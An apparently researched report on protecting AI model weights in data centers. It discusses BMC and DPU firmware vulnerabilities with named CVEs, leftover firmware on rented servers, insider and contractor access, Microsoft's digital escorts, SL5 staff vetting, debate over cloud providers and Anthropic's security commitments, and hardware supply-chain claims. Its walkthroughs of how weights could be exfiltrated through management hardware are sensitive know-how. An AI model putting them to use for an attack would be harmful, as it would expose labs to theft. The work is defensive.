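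Another open question is how separate the power, cooling and fire suppression must be for Red Zones at different locations. Separate systems would be expensive, but a shared one could let a single fault stop several zones, and its wiring might carry signals out of them. An older US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-232A*, requires separate power distribution for protected and unprotected equipment, with encryption or filters on every signal line between them. That rule doesn't cover two protected zones that share a chiller plant. Until this question is settled, a lab can't know how much equipment an SL5 campus would need to duplicate.

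### What buying the building changes

Buying the building removes the landlord, who could demand access or cut off a tenant. The lab also chooses the guards, the fire-suppression contractor and the building-control vendor, and decides whether building controls may touch the server networks. Confidentiality may still depend on these parties after the purchase, but the lab can now see their contracts and replace them. The lab would also know whether the utility could run the site's generators, which Cloudflare apparently did not know.

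Thiergart and colleagues want shielding designed into the construction wherever practicable, which is also easier for an owner. But a lab that leases a built-to-order building could ask for the same thing. A lab that occupies a whole building, owned or rented, has no neighbours on its electrical system.

A lab that owns its data center still depends, for the most part, on the utility, the water supplier, the fuel company and the carriers. It can generate electricity on site, which Brookings considers one of the more promising ways around long waits for a grid connection, but it would then depend on suppliers of natural gas and turbines. Encryption with keys the lab controls does far more than owning the building to keep a carrier from reading the weights.

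A lone site may also have fewer fallbacks than a cloud. The Flexential building lost power again in March 2024, when four switchboards failed together, apparently in part because of incorrect breaker settings. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, in *Major data center power failure (again)*, reported that Cloudflare's control systems were working normally seven minutes later, without human intervention, because the company had spent the months since the previous outage preparing its other data centers to take over. Owning the building would have let Cloudflare check the breaker settings itself, but the other data centers kept the service running.

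A lab with a single campus has nowhere to move its work if its machines stop. A training run can resume later from its last saved copy, but customers using a finished model will notice the outage at once. To give them a fallback, the lab would have to keep a second copy of the weights at another site, and that site's guards, carriers and building controls would each need to go through the same test.

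## Trace who controls the remote management hardware

Cooling software that shares a network with the servers is dangerous mainly because each server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is also on that network. Someone who logs in to a BMC from another continent can do much of what a technician at the rack could do. Anyone with that login is therefore part of the trusted computing base, regardless of who owns the building.

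### A second computer inside each server

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. It runs on standby power, so it starts before the server and keeps running when the server is off. HD Moore (2026) says in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that only cutting the mains stops it. Moore runs runZero, which finds and catalogues devices on other companies' networks.

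Data centers use BMCs so that staff don't have to walk to a rack whenever a server freezes. Through a BMC, an administrator can switch the server on or off, see its screen and use its keyboard. They can also attach a virtual disk, a file that the server treats as a plugged-in drive, and start the server from it. The BMC also lets them change the startup settings and install new firmware, the low-level software stored on the server's chips.

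The BMC sits beneath the operating system because it controls what the server starts from. Its firmware is on a separate chip, so reinstalling the operating system or replacing the drives doesn't clean it. Moore's example is iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in the BMCs of HPE servers in 2021. It simulated firmware upgrades, so an administrator who tried to overwrite it could easily believe the upgrade had worked.

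How directly a BMC leads to the weights depends on the server. Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, describes the BMC as more privileged than the machine it manages, with continual access to the machine's files and memory. Its access to weights in the accelerators' own memory is less direct. An intruder who restarted a server from his own virtual disk would lose the contents of that memory and interrupt the training run, which staff should notice. The server's drives would still be encrypted, and he could read them only if the key system released keys without checking what software the machine had started. Altering the firmware and waiting for a routine restart would be slower but much harder to notice.

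The management port is also fast enough to carry the weights out. At one gigabit per second, for example, transferring one terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours. The management network normally carries commands and temperature readings, so a transfer that large should be easy to notice if anyone is watching. An attacker could bypass the SL5 draft's physical cap on outgoing bandwidth if the management network had its own uncapped external connection.

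### One network for the whole cluster

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with eight in each server has 12,500 BMCs. The out-of-band network connects them all. It usually also connects the switches and the controllers in the cooling units and power shelves, which supply each rack's electricity. Keeping this network separate lets administrators repair the main network when it fails.

The separation may be less complete than a network diagram shows. Moore explains that some BMCs have a dedicated port, while others share the server's ordinary port and so sit behind switch rules written for the server. The board's designer decides which options exist, and on many machines an administrator can change the mode with a command, so someone has to check the actual servers.

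*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft report for the US standards institute NIST numbered SP 800-239, divides an AI data center's computing environment into four zones: computing, data storage, access (where users and outside data come in) and management. The BMCs are in the computing and storage zones. The out-of-band network links them to the management zone, which also contains the job scheduler and the tools that set who may log in.

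Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware attacks among the most significant threats to AI data centers, because firmware runs with high privileges and malicious changes to it survive a reinstallation. Their section on BMCs lists leaked credentials, remote access through insecure interfaces, exploitable memory errors, and intruders moving from the BMC into the server's operating system.

That list comes from NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. NVIDIA's researchers examined a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. Without the source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. They also got from the BMC into the server's operating system without a user account. They tested only one package, on a machine with an unencrypted disk, so a well-configured cluster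 would be harder to attack. But NVIDIA's DGX H100 AI servers also rely on BMCs, and the company was concerned enough about its suppliers' code to analyze it.

The NIST draft has gaps that matter to a buyer. Guo and Tomlinson don't estimate how likely these attacks are. They leave power and cooling systems to a separate project, although those systems may share a network with the BMCs. They recommend a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that checks software before it runs, but their chapter on solutions doesn't mention BMCs by name.

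In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation called the management plane a "blast radius multiplier", where the blast radius is how much of a system one compromise can damage. An attacker who steals one BMC password controls one server if every BMC has its own password, but controls all 12,500 if the BMCs share a password or if he gets into the program that stores them. The foundation advises operators to treat the management plane as "Tier-0", the class of systems that control all the others. It reached this conclusion by comparing security standards with the design of training clusters, and did not measure how often such compromises spread.

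### How a cloud keeps control of a rented server

Besides the BMC, many rented servers contain a second computer that the customer doesn't control, called a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. NVIDIA's BlueField is a common example. The cloud company runs its software on the card and gives the customer the rest of the server.

The card can present the customer's operating system with what looks like an ordinary drive and network connection, while the cloud company decides what is behind each. A customer with full administrator rights on the server may still be unable to move it to another network. This lets the cloud company keep its customers apart without a hypervisor. The design is sensible because a hostile customer can't switch off a barrier that runs on a computer the cloud company controls.

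A lab that rents "bare metal" servers still has to trust the provider. Someone who controls the card that supplies the startup disk may be able to change the operating system before the lab's software loads. Network cards in AI clusters also read and write memory directly, for speed, so a malicious card might access the weights unless the server restricts which memory the card can use. The Foundation for American Innovation counts DPUs among the parts that enlarge the trusted computing base. It adds that buyers have little bargaining power over the security of this hardware because only a few companies make it.

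A lab that buys its servers can leave the DPUs out or run them itself, but it still depends on the manufacturer's code. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* describes a high-risk BlueField flaw, CVE-2025-23256, that could let someone with local access to the card's management interface alter its configuration. No attacks had been reported at the time. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) reports that NVIDIA issued more fixes for its BlueField and ConnectX network products on 28 July 2026.

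### What an earlier customer can leave behind

Eclypsium tested what remains on a rented server when it passes from one customer to the next. The company rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, changed one harmless bit in the BMC firmware, added an extra BMC user and returned the machine. It then rented servers through a different account until it got the same one back, which it recognised by the serial number. IBM had removed the extra user, but the altered firmware and old BMC logs were still there, and the BMC's root password hadn't changed.

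Eclypsium told IBM in September 2018 and published the results on 26 February 2019. IBM had responded publicly the day before. It rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium gave it 9.3 out of 10. They also disagreed about whether IBM had fixed it. Tech Monitor reported Eclypsium's claim that it still had unauthorised access to a machine in IBM's cloud that morning, even though IBM had reportedly rewritten the firmware.

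The experiment showed that a change could survive, though Eclypsium didn't plant working spy software and reported no real victim. It had chosen a data center with few servers of that type to improve its chances of getting the same one back. Eclypsium thought the weakness was common to many providers, but an experiment on one cloud in 2018 is weak evidence of how carefully a GPU cloud cleans its machines now. A lab considering a rental could ask the provider whether it rewrites all firmware between customers, and request evidence that it does.

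Guo and Tomlinson still regard the route as open in 2026. They write that attacks on a server's startup firmware become feasible when an attacker rents the whole machine or breaks into its BMC. They also warn that the next tenant may be able to read sensitive data if nobody properly clears an accelerator's memory. A lab that buys new servers avoids earlier tenants, although second-hand machines or reconditioned parts would bring back some of the risk.

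### Flaws in the makers' firmware

An organization that buys its own servers still has to trust the companies that write the firmware. On 11 March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware that let a remote attacker bypass the login on the baseboard management controller (BMC). Censys' *July 2 Advisory* lists its severity as 10 out of 10. Eclypsium says servers from AMD, Arm, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro use the firmware.

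CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw on 25 June to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. CISA cited evidence of active exploitation but named no victims. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives a deadline of 16 July to apply the maker's remedy, or to stop using the product if there was none. An organisation that waited for the listing started work 106 days after the disclosure and had 21 days to meet the deadline. CISA can list a flaw only after somebody has used it, so waiting for the catalogue is a poor plan for a lab that spies are targeting.

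Supermicro's repairs took much longer. A BMC is supposed to reject firmware that lacks the maker's valid digital signature, and in January 2025 Supermicro patched a flaw in that check. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported that researchers at the firmware-security company Binarly had found a way around the patch and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro fixed these two flaws (CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198), but Binarly got around both fixes. Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, confirmed that they worked but noted that Supermicro was still using the same signing keys.

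The Supermicro flaws were harder for outsiders to exploit than AMI's because uploading firmware usually requires BMC administrator access. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* suggests that an attacker might trick an administrator into installing a malicious file, which could give access to the server and spread to neighbouring ones. If a lab rents its servers, a dishonest employee of the provider would already have administrator access. That employee could install malicious firmware that remained after he left the job, and a lab that later bought those servers would get it too.

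GPU servers have additional controllers. In NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, a separate controller manages the GPU board. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw, published that September, that might let a BMC administrator take over this controller. Possible results include information disclosure and tampering. A BMC login could therefore have given its holder more access to the GPU board than their job might require.

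The machines that manage the networks between accelerators need the same attention. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) warned on 26 August about vulnerabilities in Unified Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's software for running those networks. NVIDIA's fixes that month also covered switch software for GB300 racks, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026).

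More patches are coming. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists newly discovered vulnerabilities in products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, H3C and Fujitsu, in the open-source firmware OpenBMC, and in power equipment from Raritan. The company is withholding technical details until the makers have had time to respond. In his Black Hat talk, Moore reported 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. Language models helped with the work, using 38 billion tokens in a month. If they make flaws easier to find, whoever does the patching can expect more of it.

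### Who holds the passwords, the signing keys and the network

A lab could control the BMC passwords but not which firmware the BMCs accept as genuine. Manufacturers sign firmware updates with private keys, and someone who stole a key might be able to produce malicious firmware that every matching server would install. The table lists who usually holds the passwords and keys, though contracts vary.

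| Arrangement | BMC passwords | Firmware signing keys | Management network | Control of any DPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared or reserved cloud | Cloud company | Makers, or cloud company for its own designs | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Bare-metal rental | GPU cloud | Makers | GPU cloud | GPU cloud |
| Colocation | Lab | Makers | Lab for servers; colocation company for building equipment | Lab |
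| Built-to-order lease | Lab | Makers | Lab for servers; facility operator for building equipment | Lab |
| Joint venture | Depends on agreement | Makers | Depends on agreement | Depends on agreement |
| Self-owned, contractor-run | Lab or contractor | Makers | Lab or contractor | Lab or contractor |
| Self-owned, self-run | Lab | Makers | Lab | Lab |

A lab gets control of the management passwords when it stops renting servers and administers its own, which it can do in somebody else's building. Buying the building also gives the lab control over the power and cooling equipment and over who may plug a device into the management network. A lab that buys a campus but hires a contractor to administer the servers may gain very little, because the contractor's staff could hold the same logins that the cloud company's staff did.

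In almost every row, the makers keep the signing keys and the firmware's source code. A lab with enough engineers could run OpenBMC and sign its own builds on hardware that allows it. The lab would then depend on its own programmers and the OpenBMC contributors instead of a maker's programmers. OpenBMC is also on runZero's list of affected products.

### What the lab then has to do itself

When a lab takes over the passwords, it also takes over work that its cloud company did or should have done. The lab first needs to list every BMC, DPU, switch and power controller, with its firmware version and who can log in. Without that list, it can't tell which machines a new security advisory affects. If it patches 99% of 12,500 servers, 125 remain vulnerable, and an intruder needs only one of them to get onto the management network.

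NVIDIA advises security teams to keep BMCs on isolated management networks, never expose them to the internet, patch aggressively, and watch for changes in firmware, settings and logins. It also advises asking vendors how they build and test the firmware. Ivanov recommends downloading firmware only from the maker, checking each file's cryptographic fingerprint before installing it, and turning on the hardware root of trust where available. The lab also needs rules that block traffic between BMCs, since most don't need to communicate with each other.

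Some patches require a restart, and a lab in the middle of a long training run will be tempted to delay them. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing an attack. Before an emergency happens, the lab therefore needs to give someone the authority to stop a run, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on finishing it.

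A large cloud company may do all this better than a lab with three firmware engineers, in which case the lab would have a smaller but weaker trusted computing base.

Outsiders can see some signs of neglect, most plainly a BMC that anyone can reach from the internet. Moore's 2026 scan found 83,659 of these, excluding 27,796 devices that looked like decoys. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Network World, 2026) reported that more than 36,000 exposed BMCs still had a flaw from 2013. These figures cover servers of every kind, not AI labs in particular, but a lab or its auditor can run the same check on the lab's own addresses. Job advertisements are weaker evidence. A lab that claims to run its own cluster but never hires anyone to work on firmware or server management has probably given the work to a contractor or left it undone.

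Other signs are visible only from inside: one password for many BMCs, administrators who reach the management network from their everyday laptops, or departed staff whose accounts still work. An auditor could ask when the lab installed the fix for CVE-2024-54085, or why it didn't need to, and how it confirmed the installation, because iLOBleed showed that a BMC's own report of its firmware version isn't proof.

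For the hypothetical Lab H, buying the building would not settle what the server maker's "on-site service" includes. If the maker's engineers have standing BMC logins to diagnose faults remotely, Lab H depends on them for confidentiality both before and after the purchase.

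## Count the people and companies with access to the machines

If the server maker's engineers have BMC logins at Lab H, an engineer could misuse his login without his employer's knowledge, or the employer could tell him to use it. An engineer who acts without his employer is an individual insider, who may have been bribed or threatened, or may have applied for the job in order to steal. The employer is an institutional insider. Its managers can send staff to a rack, and a court can order it to cooperate.

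Cameras, access logs and supervisors help catch individuals. But on rented compute the operator controls all three, so they do little against the operator itself.

### Who can reach a rack or a console

In a typical data center, employees, contractors, vendors and manufacturers' field technicians "work side by side", according to STACK Infrastructure's *Introducing the Data Center Safety Awareness Certificate*. STACK, which develops and runs data centers, was arguing for a common safety course, partly because more people and systems were sharing the same floors.

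The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Person | What they can reach | Employer when the lab rents servers | Employer when the lab owns and runs the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technicians | Racks, often with BMC logins | Operator | Lab |
| Remote hands | Racks, on a customer's request | Facility operator | Lab's own technicians do this work |
| Makers' field engineers | Failed servers and switches, sometimes with diagnostic logins | Maker | Maker |
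| Cabling contractors | Racks and network links | Contractor | Contractor |
| Power and cooling contractors | Plant rooms, and racks with liquid cooling | Contractor | Contractor |
| Guards | Doors, cameras and the badge system | Facility operator or guard company | Lab or guard company |
| Cleaners | Halls, often at quiet times | Contractor | Contractor |
| Remote administrators | Consoles, from anywhere | Operator | Lab |

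A cleaner probably couldn't extract the weights without help, but he could plug in a device that someone more skilled had prepared. A lab that counted only people with badges would miss remote administrators.

### How many people, and how many visits

Published staffing figures for large AI campuses vary widely. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Gizmodo reported 57 permanent jobs. A spokesperson for the developer, Crusoe, expected more than 100, including technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Texas Standard later reported about 300, as well as roughly 6,000 workers on site during construction. For another Stargate campus in neighboring Shackelford County, the *Oracle OAI Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025) promises more than 1,600 onsite jobs.

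Size explains only part of the difference. The Abilene campus will draw 1.2 gigawatts, according to R&D World, and the research organisation Epoch AI projects 2 gigawatts for Shackelford. The highest job figure for Abilene works out to about 250 jobs per gigawatt, compared with 800 at Shackelford. Gizmodo notes that companies often use job numbers to win tax breaks, so the larger promises may be too high. On the other hand, a count of a company's employees can leave out the contractors who work beside them. None of these figures shows how many people can enter a data hall.

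Still, 300 and 1,600 give a usable range. If, for illustration, each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one does so is about 3% a year with 300 people and 15% with 1,600. If a theft always needed two dishonest people, and any two could arrange to work together, those chances would fall to about 0.04% and 1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because an intelligence service that knew it needed two people would try to recruit a pair.

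People also need to visit the racks often because accelerators break. R&D World gives Abilene's capacity as up to 400,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators. The replacement rates below are assumptions, as is the staffing of two people for one hour per visit. A full-time job is 1,800 hours a year.

| Accelerators replaced per year | Rack visits per year | Rack visits per day | Full-time jobs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
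| 1% | 4,000 | 11 | 4 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 55 | 22 |
| 10% | 40,000 | 110 | 44 |

Technicians could make fewer visits by leaving broken parts in place and replacing several at once, but failed drives, cables, fans and pumps would add visits. Even at the lowest rate, someone opens a rack about every two hours, so a dishonest technician would usually have a legitimate reason to be there. Sending two people every time would take a few dozen staff at most (last column), which is cheap for a campus that costs billions of dollars.

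### Agencies and subcontractors

Data Center Dynamics found at least 35 vacancies for technicians at Abilene on Oracle's job site, plus several for night technicians, three for site leads and one for a physical security manager. Oracle, which leases capacity there, required applicants to be willing to live within 50 miles. An employer that has to fill dozens of jobs before a fixed opening date, in a place where few people have done the work, will be tempted to hurry the background checks, though these listings aren't evidence that Oracle vetted anyone badly.

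Subcontracting makes vetting harder to verify. A lab might require its operator to vet everyone who enters the halls. The operator might then hire a cooling company that borrows two technicians from an agency for a week. The lab's requirement binds only the operator unless each subcontract repeats it. Thiergart and colleagues want main contractors to pass security requirements down to subcontractors, but the lab would still have to find out whether the agency had done the checks.

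### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft relied on a global workforce, so it hired US-based "digital escorts" with security clearances to work on the foreign engineers' behalf. An engineer briefly described a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort pasted the engineer's commands into the government's cloud.

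Escorts often lacked the skill to judge what the commands did. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea. One escort told ProPublica, "we really can't tell". Some escorts worked for Insight Global, a staffing contractor that said it evaluated their technical skills and trained them. A project manager who helped recruit escorts around 2016 recalled warning Microsoft that the pay was too low to attract people suited to the job.

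Microsoft said that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it had described the escorts to the government. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he had helped develop the escort system, said that safeguards such as audit logs left minimal risk. ProPublica later obtained Microsoft's security plan for the Defense Department and found no reference to foreign engineers. The Pentagon's IT agency hadn't known about the escorts until ProPublica asked. ProPublica found a way that spies could have gained access but no proof that any had used it, and the Pentagon began investigating whether the engineers had compromised national security.

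Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on these systems that July. The Pentagon later banned its cloud suppliers from using staff based in China. ProPublica reported that the new rules also require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to, and require logs that identify the escort and the person being escorted and record the commands.

The Defense Department can set conditions that few private customers could, and it still didn't know who was maintaining its machines. An AI lab that rents servers should therefore ask where the operator's remote support staff are and who employs them. If the lab buys its own servers, those staff no longer have access, though the server makers may offer remote support of their own.

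### What the SL5 draft requires of staff

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, which measure how much access a person has. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. They are separate from RAND's five security levels.

Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the organisation also interviews applicants and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. From SenL-3 upwards, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they face further restrictions that continue after they leave. Monitoring is also more intensive at higher levels.

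Only people with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff with SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and the organisation logs everything they do. Some operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, so that an administrator at a console can't copy the weights alone.

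The draft sets a vetting level for escorts but, unlike the Pentagon's new rules, doesn't require them to be technically qualified. This could matter a lot at an SL5 site, because the SL5 Network has no outside connections and a manufacturer's engineer in another country could help only by telling someone on site what to do. If that person didn't understand the instructions, the lab would have the same problem that Microsoft had with its digital escorts.

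Thiergart and colleagues call their framework the closest that private companies can feasibly come to government clearances, but say it may not be enough. A company can use only the records it may lawfully obtain, while a state can spend years preparing a recruit. They suggest that labs may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also haven't settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether the monitoring is feasible under state laws such as those in California and Illinois.

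Government clearances are an alternative, but Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that the US process is too slow for AI companies. She also thought labs depended on many foreign technical staff they couldn't replace. She was speaking mainly about researchers and engineers, and a lab might find it easier to hire only citizens as technicians and guards. That would at least make clearances possible for the people who handle the hardware.

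A lab that runs its own site can introduce these levels by changing its hiring rules. A tenant would have to persuade its operator to do so, and the operator may not want to re-vet hundreds of people for one customer. Neither can do the kind of background check that a government can.

### Habryka's argument about cloud companies

All these rules assume that the company enforcing them is honest. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, questioned that assumption in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out the precautions the company would take as its models became more capable.

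Anthropic began applying a tier of precautions called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 models to be highly protected against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams".

Habryka reasoned that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many of their cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too, so he inferred that the weights were in many of these companies' ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, the company's team could reach the machines and alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or logs that the provider couldn't falsify.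 He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed models, including in the cloud. He wouldn't discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the policy didn't cover Habryka's scenario. An update on 14 May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

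They disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka estimated that counting the cloud companies' staff as insiders would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky had in mind people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom he thought worked at Anthropic. He wasn't sure why the policy's wording was broader and said he would push for a clarification. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy.

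The definition matters for judging Anthropic's promise, but not for counting the trusted computing base. A cloud executive who could get the weights belongs in the base, however the policy classifies him.

It is less clear whether he could. One commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, which isolates customers' servers. The commenter said that no Amazon employee has any way to access customer data on it, and that the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would compromise this claim. Habryka replied that there is a long history of attacks by people with unlimited access to the hardware. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorised access would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he wasn't confident of this.

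I think the Nitro reply is a stronger answer to the threat from individuals at Amazon than to the threat from Amazon itself. A system with no administrator login could stop a dishonest technician, but Amazon designs the system and could in principle change it. An outside review is evidence about the version the reviewers saw. A lab that fears Amazon itself would need a way to check what is running on the machines it rents.

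Even if a cloud company could steal the weights, it might have no reason to. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. In a Twitter exchange that Habryka quoted, Max Hodak said that it would almost certainly be a felony and that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. Habryka compared such a theft to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which executives committed despite the huge consequences. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

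Habryka also described a world in which theft might pay. In a simplified version, 30% of Microsoft's value depends on having the best model, stealing the weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. Theft would pay if the expected loss were smaller than that, so getting caught would have to cost less than 30% of the company's value, or less than 6% if the chance of getting caught were 50%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that executives go to prison.

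The risk of getting caught does a lot to deter theft, and an operator that controls the access logs can reduce that risk. A customer could make theft less attractive, though not impossible, by having its own cameras and its own copy of the logs.

### Court orders and government pressure

A law-abiding operator may still have to act against its customer, as the jabber.ru and Lavabit cases suggest. If a lab rents its servers, a government can serve an order on the operator and may forbid the operator to tell the lab. The location of the servers may not protect the lab, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 can require American cloud providers to hand over customer data they control even when it is stored abroad.

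If the lab owns and runs its site, officials generally have to bring any legal order to the lab itself. The lab may still have to comply, but it will know about the order and can challenge it in court. This advantage matters most at a site in another country.

Governments can also pressure individuals. Jeremy Daum, a China specialist at Yale Law School, told ProPublica that Chinese people and companies would struggle to refuse if the security forces asked them directly for help. A lab that owns its whole campus could still employ someone a foreign government could threaten.

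### Which insiders leave after a purchase

When a lab buys its site and runs it, the former operator leaves the trusted computing base as an institution. The operator's executives can no longer send anyone to the racks or alter the logs, and a court order served on the operator no longer gives access to the machines. This is a real gain if the operator was a cloud company that also develops AI models, since it would know how to use a competitor's weights.

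Most of the people with access would probably stay. A lab that took over a site like Abilene would immediately need experienced technicians within commuting distance, and the obvious candidates would be those already working there. Hiring them would preserve their knowledge of the machines but also keep any spy among them. The lab could vet them again first, though it would be under pressure not to dismiss many during a training run. The manufacturers' engineers and the cabling contractors would also keep coming.

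If the lab paid a contractor to run the site, the contractor would become the new institutional insider. A contractor that doesn't build AI models has less use for stolen weights than Google or Microsoft does, so it may be less likely to steal them for itself. But a foreign intelligence service may find the contractor easier to infiltrate, especially if the contractor spends less on security than a large cloud company does.

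A lab's own employees can also steal. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Self-operation also puts the guards, logs and encryption keys under the same managers, so a dishonest executive at the lab might need fewer accomplices. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a lab's certification of its own building provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The lab could hire an outside auditor to check on its managers, but an auditor who needed to inspect the racks would add to the number of people with access.

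## Check the builders and suppliers that remain after a purchase

When a lab takes over a site, the operator's staff can leave, but the servers' chips and firmware stay, along with anything the builders hid in the walls. The builders and suppliers had access before the lab's guards and cameras arrived. They couldn't have copied the weights, because the site held none yet, but they could have left something that would help a thief or saboteur later.

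### From empty land to the first training run

Architects and engineers first decide where the doors, cables and cooling pipes will go. A general contractor then hires the trades, such as electricians, pipefitters and drywall crews. Abilene had roughly 6,000 construction workers, about twenty times the highest published figure for permanent jobs there.

Transformers and cooling units arrive during construction. The servers come later, with parts and firmware from many companies. Finally, commissioning engineers test whether everything works together. They often need administrator access to the power and cooling controls, and they may be the last outsiders with that access before the lab takes over.

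The table gives examples for an ordinary commercial project.

| Who | What a hostile insider could leave | Best time to find it | Does a cloud customer depend on the same supplier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designers | A duct or cable route that bypasses a guarded door | Design review | No, on the operator's or landlord's designers |
| General contractor and trades | A hidden radio or an extra cable | Before the walls close | No, on the operator's or landlord's builders |
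| Transformer makers | A remote-control device that can cut the power | Before connection | Possibly |
| Cooling suppliers | A controller with a secret remote login | Before it joins a network | Possibly |
| Accelerator maker | An altered circuit | During design or manufacture | Usually |
| Memory vendors | A chip that corrupts data | During manufacture | Usually |
| Network vendors | A switch that copies traffic | Testing before use | Often |
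| Server assembler | An extra or substituted part | Inspection on delivery | Often |
| Firmware authors | A hidden way past the login | Code review, if the buyer can get the code | Often |
| Commissioning engineers | A forgotten account or a modem | Handover | No, on the operator's engineers |

A lab that builds its own campus can choose the designers, builders and commissioning engineers. But it will probably buy its accelerators from the same maker as a cloud company, and its machines will often have the same assembler and firmware authors. It can't buy the accelerators' fast memory separately, because that memory comes in the same package.

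A lab that buys a finished data center shrinks its trusted computing base less than one that builds its own, because it must still trust the original builders. If the hypothetical Lab H buys its Ohio site from the developer, it will have had no chance to vet the electricians who wired the halls. It could replace the building-control computers, change every password, and pay specialists to search for hidden transmitters. But opening every wall would be impractical, especially during a training run next door.

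### Bloomberg's claim about Supermicro

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted grain-sized spy chips on server motherboards made by the California company Supermicro. According to SecurityWeek, the report drew on 17 sources and described more than 30 American targets, including Apple, Amazon and government agencies.

Nearly everyone involved denied it. In AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, Amazon's cloud security chief Steve Schmidt wrote that the company had never found a malicious chip in any of its data centers or in the servers of Elemental, the supposed source of the discovery, which Amazon acquired in 2015. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had no reason to doubt the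 companies.

In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2018) called the attack plausible but didn't believe Bloomberg's report. He argued that if someone had put chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph of one would already have appeared. He also thought spies had easier and less obvious ways to get into network equipment.

Bloomberg published a longer article in February 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, it alleged that in 2010 the Defense Department had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China because of secret chips on Supermicro boards. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, recommended the article and quoted a passage that relied on 14 former officials. Five of them described an FBI investigation that began around 2012 and used surveillance warrants to monitor a small group of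 Supermicro workers.

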